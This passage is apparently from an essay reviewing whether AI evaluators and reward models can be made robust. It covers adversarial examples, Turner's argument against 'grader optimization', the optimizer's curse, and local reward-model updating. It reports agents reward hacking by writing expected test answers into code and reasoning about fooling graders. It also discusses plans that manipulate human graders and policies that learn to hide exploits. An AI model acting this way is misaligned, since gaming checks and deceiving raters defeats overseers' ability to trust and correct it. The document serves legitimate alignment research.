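Fort's example of such a method was "ensemble everything everywhere", the defence that Zhang and colleagues later showed to be fragile. If anything, this failure supports the pessimistic half of the analogy. A standard test gave the wrong answer even though the labels were known and the attack was exactly defined, and an evaluator of plans would be harder to test.

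Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking defences against adversarial examples, presented his field's history as a warning to alignment researchers in a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said the field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years "and got nowhere".

Fort also believes that no small change to a picture of a cat would make a person see a rocket, even if the attacker could compute gradients through the person's brain. If so, the brain shows that a robust evaluator can exist. The changes that Gaziv and colleagues used were visible, so they don't refute his belief. Experiments would refute it if they fooled people at ordinary viewing times with much smaller changes, optimized against better models of human vision.

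If the analogy holds, methods that work in vision should also help elsewhere. The first attempts to apply adversarial training to reward models helped, but mostly by slowing attacks.

### Having an evaluator and aiming at its score

Alex Turner rejects the goal of building a secure evaluator. In 2022 he and Garrett Baker argued in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* that the problem comes from designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. Suppose the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. An actor that aims for the highest estimate isn't aiming for diamonds, so a plan that fools the grader serves it as well as a plan that works. Turner and Baker expect the same failure with goals as simple as planting flowers, so they don't blame it on the complexity of human values.

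One illustration is a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the boy comes to care about doing whatever she would rate as hard work, and in the other he comes to care about working hard. The two boys behave alike at first. But as the first boy learns more about his mother, he finds ways to raise her rating that have nothing to do with hard work, such as spending time near a gym teacher she likes, while the second boy has no reason to look for them.

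This stems from the "optimizer's curse", the tendency for the highest-rated option to be overrated. Suppose all plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-scoring of three plans is overrated by about 0.8, the best of 1,000 by 3.2, and the best of a million by 4.9. With errors like these, even searching through vastly more plans does limited harm. The danger comes from rare plans that the grader enormously overrates, such as one containing an argument that manipulates the person grading it, and from an actor clever enough to construct such a plan without sampling millions of others.

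Turner doesn't object to evaluators as such, and uses the term "grader optimization" only when the grader's output is the main or only thing an agent is trying to increase. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluator. If their only goal were to find the plan they would rate as most fun, they would be optimizing the evaluator's output, and might do best by tampering with their own judgment.

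An agent that wants diamonds can make mistakes too, but if it can reflect on its own thinking, it will try to avoid plans that would deceive it, because deception would leave it with fewer diamonds. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* argues that robust grading is unnecessary as well as extremely hard.

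PGD against an image classifier is pure grader optimization by Turner's definition, because the search responds only to the score. Training a policy on a reward model isn't necessarily grader optimization. The counselling policy that began most of its replies with "Okay" could have learned to do this without aiming for a high score, because training reinforced whatever scored well. Turner's argument is about what a trained agent is trying to do, and he exempts the use of scores during training. Developers who follow his advice may therefore still need a reliable evaluator to train the agent.

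### Whether direct values avoid the problem

Critics replied that Turner had only moved the problem. If the training process sometimes rewards pictures of diamonds by mistake, the agent may come to value the pictures and will then use all its intelligence to pursue them. Its designers still see a clever search for the gap between what they wanted and what they specified, even though the agent isn't fooling itself.

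Turner answered that values, unlike graders, don't have to be perfect. A person who loses one of many habits connected with sweets still likes sweets, and doesn't start searching for the strangest thing that counts as a sweet. A critic responded that the risk is a value directed at the wrong thing, not a missing piece of the right value. Turner accepts that bad values would be deadly in a powerful agent. In the discussion of the essay with Baker, he wrote that he had no way to get the benefits of search without the risks.

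Another commenter thought the argument applied only to simple graders that are never updated and must evaluate an enormous range of plans. After talking with the commenter, Turner attributed most of the disagreement to unclear writing and added the narrower definition of grader optimization.

Turner's argument is a good reason not to make an evaluator's score an agent's goal, since doing so adds a failure that occurs even when training goes as planned. The argument doesn't show that giving an agent the right values directly is any easier. To compare the two designs, researchers would need to know how far the values of trained agents differ from the intended ones, and whether agents trained with graders come to care about the grader anyway.

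Turner argues in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that the cheating seen in recent models is mostly a matter of finding unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers to a test directly into a program. Training may have reinforced these solutions without making reward the models' goal. He notes a lack of experiments on whether models choose actions because those actions maximize reward, apart from experiments on tampering with the reward mechanism.

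MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents often cheat on automated tests and reason explicitly about fooling the grader, sometimes while referring to instructions not to do so. Some agents therefore do model their graders, but a high grade may not be their ultimate goal, because an agent can also reason about the grader as an obstacle to finishing a task.

An OpenAI experiment tests whether a model follows a grader's preference when it conflicts with another authority's. The researchers train the model on invented documents in which automated graders reward one of two equivalent ways of writing a loop in a program, while the other authority prefers the alternative. That authority may be the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an EU regulation. If the model regularly used the style that graders reward over the one its user or developer prefers, that would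 be evidence against Turner's expectation, though a preference about programming style may not extend to high-stakes decisions.

### An evaluator that only has to be accurate nearby

A commenter on FAR AI's essay took a position between hardening evaluators and abandoning the design. In ordinary training on human feedback, the reward model only has to rank the responses the current policy is likely to produce. When the policy starts to exploit an error, the bad responses appear in the next batch that people rate, and the updated reward model stops rewarding them. On this view, poor robustness mainly means developers need more human ratings, and larger models have so far tended to need fewer.

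Under Gao and colleagues' formula for over-optimization, a search that goes half as far as the point of peak quality, measured by the square root of the KL divergence, still achieves 75% of the maximum gain. If updating the reward model then restored the same curve around the new policy, developers could keep making progress with a series of short searches, each stopping well before quality starts to fall.

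One coauthor of the essay agreed in part, but questioned how many updates this would take. The reward model might generalize well from each correction, or people might have to point out nearly every exploit separately, which could take exponentially more ratings. Models have remained vulnerable even after as much explicit adversarial training as is practical, and the coauthor saw no reason why the implicit version should do better. Training could also need more ratings once it has to teach abilities beyond those in human data, rather than bring out abilities the model already has.

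They also disagreed about how much harm a temporary error does. The commenter expected a policy that exploits its reward model to be less useful but not dangerous. The author worried that even briefly rewarding bad behaviour could strengthen a tendency that later training teaches the policy to hide. Both positions depend on people recognizing bad responses, so neither covers a policy that learns to fool the raters.

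Experiments with reward models give the local view some support. A single round of retraining failed for Baldo and colleagues, but searching for new exploits every five steps kept quality higher for longer. Two measurements would be more informative. The first is how many new human ratings each further unit of KL divergence requires, and whether that number falls as models grow. The second is whether, in situations outside its training, a policy that was rewarded for an exploit and then corrected behaves differently from one that never received the reward.

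FAR AI's rollback proposal could supply the second comparison. Developers train a policy on the current reward model, collect human ratings of the policy's responses and use them to update the reward model. They then discard the policy, return to the previous checkpoint and train again, repeating the cycle until people approve of the result. The policy they keep has received much less reward for exploits that people can recognize. The extra training measures how much work the reward model's weaknesses add.
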